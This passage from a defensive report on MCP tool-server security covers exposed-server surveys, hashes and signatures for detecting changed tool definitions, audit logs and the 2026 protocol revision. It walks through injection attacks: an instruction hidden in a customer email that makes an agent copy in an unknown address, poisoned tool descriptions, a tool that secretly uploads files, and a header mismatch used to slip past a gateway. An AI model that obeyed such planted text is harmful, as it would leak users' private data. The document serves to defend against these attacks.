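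For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026 and found 640 working servers. Padilla sent test inputs to the tools on 414 of them and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, one server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of 0.3, which suggested that a test input had made it contact an internal cloud address. Only 19 of the 68 reports are public so far, so outsiders can't yet check the rest.

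Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in the larger survey. These shares are not comparable with the 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a token or key.

Of 464 servers online in one of the July searches, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla sees this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, though some may have been short-lived experiments. Either way, a one-time check of such a server would soon be out of date.

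These surveys mostly measure whether strangers can misuse a server, not whether the server will attack an agent. But the risks are connected, because someone who can write to a badly protected server can plant text there for other people's agents to read.

### Noticing a changed definition

A hash can also reveal a changed tool definition. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing even one character gives a completely different one. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that software connecting agents to servers do the following:

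1. When it first receives a tool list, it computes a hash of each tool's description and input format and stores it.
2. When it fetches the list again, it computes the hashes again and compares them.
3. If a hash differs, it rejects the tool or alerts the user.

The hash shows only that something changed. To show the user what changed, the host also has to keep the old definition.

The host needs to keep the hashes between sessions, because all twelve set-ups in the study fetch the tool list at most once per session. In the WhatsApp demonstration, comparing the current hash with one saved when the malicious server first started would have revealed the changed description.

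The July 2026 revision makes such comparisons easier because it no longer allows a server to give different connections different tool lists. A client can also subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed, so that the host can compare again. A malicious server can withhold these notices.

A hash can't distinguish a harmful edit from a corrected typo. PromptArmor's survey found so many rewritten tool descriptions that users who have to approve every one will probably stop reading them. A hash also doesn't help if the description was already poisoned when the user approved it.

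Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers. The developer signs each definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The client then compares the definition with the version that the user approved:

- If the version number is the same but the hash is different, the client reports possible tampering and asks for approval again.
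- If the version is newer, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the version is older, the client can allow it, warn the user or block it.

A signature shows who issued a definition, which a hash alone can't do. An impostor could copy the delivery company's tool word for word but couldn't sign it with the company's key. The signed definition also lists the permissions the tool needs, so a request for more access requires a new version.

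Bhatt and colleagues published example code but no measurements. Clients would need a reliable way to get the right public keys, developers would have to keep their private keys safe, and the system would help little until many servers and hosts used it. A dishonest developer can also sign a poisoned definition.

Hashes and signatures on tool definitions can't detect a harmful result from an unchanged tool. The definition of `get_ticket` is the same whether the customer's email is harmless or contains an attack. A server's code can also change while the definition stays the same. In one example from the ETDI paper, the operator of a wallpaper tool secretly makes it upload the user's financial files. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's technical interface, but the hash will still match if the upload doesn't change that interface.

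### What a useful log records

The NSA guidance recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. NSA analysts found that many MCP systems log little or nothing.

Suppose Dana discovers that her agent's draft reply on ticket 4182 would also send a copy to an address she doesn't know. The shop's record of that call might look like this (the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened):

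| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:17 |
| Trace identifier | 7c1e, the same for every call in this job |
| Identity | Dana, through the support agent |
| Call | `create_draft` on the email server |
| Parameters | Recipient: the customer. Copy to: the unknown address. Text: the full reply. |
| Hash of the tool definition | a41f, unchanged since approval |
| Permission | Allowed automatically, because drafts need no approval |
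| Hash of the result | 03d8 |

An investigator could use the log to find out where the address came from:

1. The trace identifier leads to the earlier calls in the job, `get_ticket` and `list_payments`.
2. The investigator fetches the ticket again, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the log.
3. If they match, this is exactly the text that the model read. A search for the unknown address finds it in an old message quoted under the customer's email, next to an instruction to copy in that address.

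If a colleague has added a note to the ticket since then, the hashes won't match. The investigator would then need a stored copy of the result to see the original text, because a hash can be used to check a text but not to recover it.

The cause may also be the poisoned description of a tool that never ran, so the host should record which tool definitions were in the context. If the instruction came from a saved note, the investigator needs to know where the note originated. Even a complete log shows only what the model had read. An address copied word for word is a strong clue, but a paraphrased instruction is harder to trace. A log of the agent's calls would have shown nothing wrong with postmark-mcp, because the calls were normal.

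Detailed logs create a privacy risk, which the guidance doesn't discuss. Dana's log contains the full text of her reply, and stored results would add customers' emails and payment records. The log then becomes another collection of private data that someone could steal, or that the shop could overlook when a customer asks it to delete hers. Keeping only hashes of the results reduces the risk but doesn't remove it for short, predictable texts. Someone with a list of customers' addresses could hash each one and look for a match. The shop could limit who may read the log and delete full results after a few weeks, but it couldn't fully investigate an attack discovered after the deletion.

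### What the July 2026 revision changed for gateways, caches and logs

Many companies send their agents' calls through a gateway, which can block or record them. The tool's name is now in a header, so the gateway can apply a rule such as "no refunds" without reading the body. A request could evade such a rule by naming a harmless tool in the header and calling another in the body, so servers reject requests in which the two differ (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A malicious server could skip this check, so a gateway that doesn't trust the server still has to read the body. The gateway usually has to read it anyway to check details such as an email's recipient.

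The new `cacheScope` label on tool lists also affects security. If the label is wrong, a shared copy of the tool list for Dana's supervisor could reach Dana. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to mark user-specific data so that caches don't share it between users.

The revision also standardised how requests carry trace identifiers. An investigator can follow a call from the host through the MCP server to the systems it contacts, provided all of them support tracing. This matters more now that MCP has no session identifier to group calls by. One of the standard fields, `baggage`, can carry any data the developer chooses, so a careless developer could use it to pass customer details to outside systems.

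Under another change, a server may request input from the user, such as a confirmation, only while it is handling a request from the client. An investigator can therefore trace the server's request back to a call and the user's action behind it.

MCP's logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to the client, is now deprecated but will work for at least another year. MCP's recommended replacements are the standard error stream (an ordinary output channel for programs) for servers on the user's machine, and OpenTelemetry (an open standard for monitoring software) for structured records. The old feature was never a full audit log, and a dishonest server could leave things out of it. The host or gateway is a better place to keep the record, because the server doesn't control what is recorded there.

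### Who should stop a poisoned definition?

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as flaws to fix:

| Project | Problem reported | Reason for rejecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP's software development kit | A server can change a definition after approval | The host should review tool calls |
| LangChain | The framework doesn't check that text from servers is authentic | The library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server provides |
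| LangChain | A function skips the input-format check for all MCP tools | It works as intended |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | A server can change a tool's input format | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| Haystack | Poisoned descriptions reach the model | Users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

The maintainers of the development kit wrote that protection comes from reviewing calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". Deepset, the company behind Haystack, agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. The AutoGen report was about Microsoft's project, not AG2, the separate community version in the main experiment.

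Shaikh and Montaruli answer that each group passes responsibility to another, so nobody takes it. They object to treating servers as trusted, since users install them from public sources where attackers can also publish them. They argue that in practice only the model's training protects users, and that protection ranged from excellent to very poor across the 18 models they tested. No model provider guarantees resistance to injection, and any update could change how resistant a model is.

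They recommend that the protocol label text as description or instruction and have clients check definitions for changes. Frameworks should scan descriptions and get a person's approval for new or changed ones. Companies that deploy agents should allow only approved servers and consider attack success rates when choosing a model.

The maintainers' argument about scanning is reasonable, because a library can't know which servers a company trusts, and a scanner that blocks harmless descriptions would break some users' agents. The argument that servers are trusted is weaker, because someone may take over a server after the user has approved it. Trusting a server's operator also doesn't make a stranger's email inside a tool result trustworthy.

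Rostamzadeh and colleagues try to settle such questions by assigning each attack to the part of the system that can stop it earliest, with another part as backup. When a definition changes after approval, they assign the first check to the registry and the approval step, with the host as backup. They call the host the last point at which software can step in before a tool runs. The host also has the credentials and the record of what the user approved, so it is best placed to compare definitions. Many developers build their hosts with frameworks such as LangChain, and would each have to write that comparison unless the framework provided it. A framework could offer it as an option without judging whether any server's text is safe, which would avoid most of the maintainers' objections to validation.
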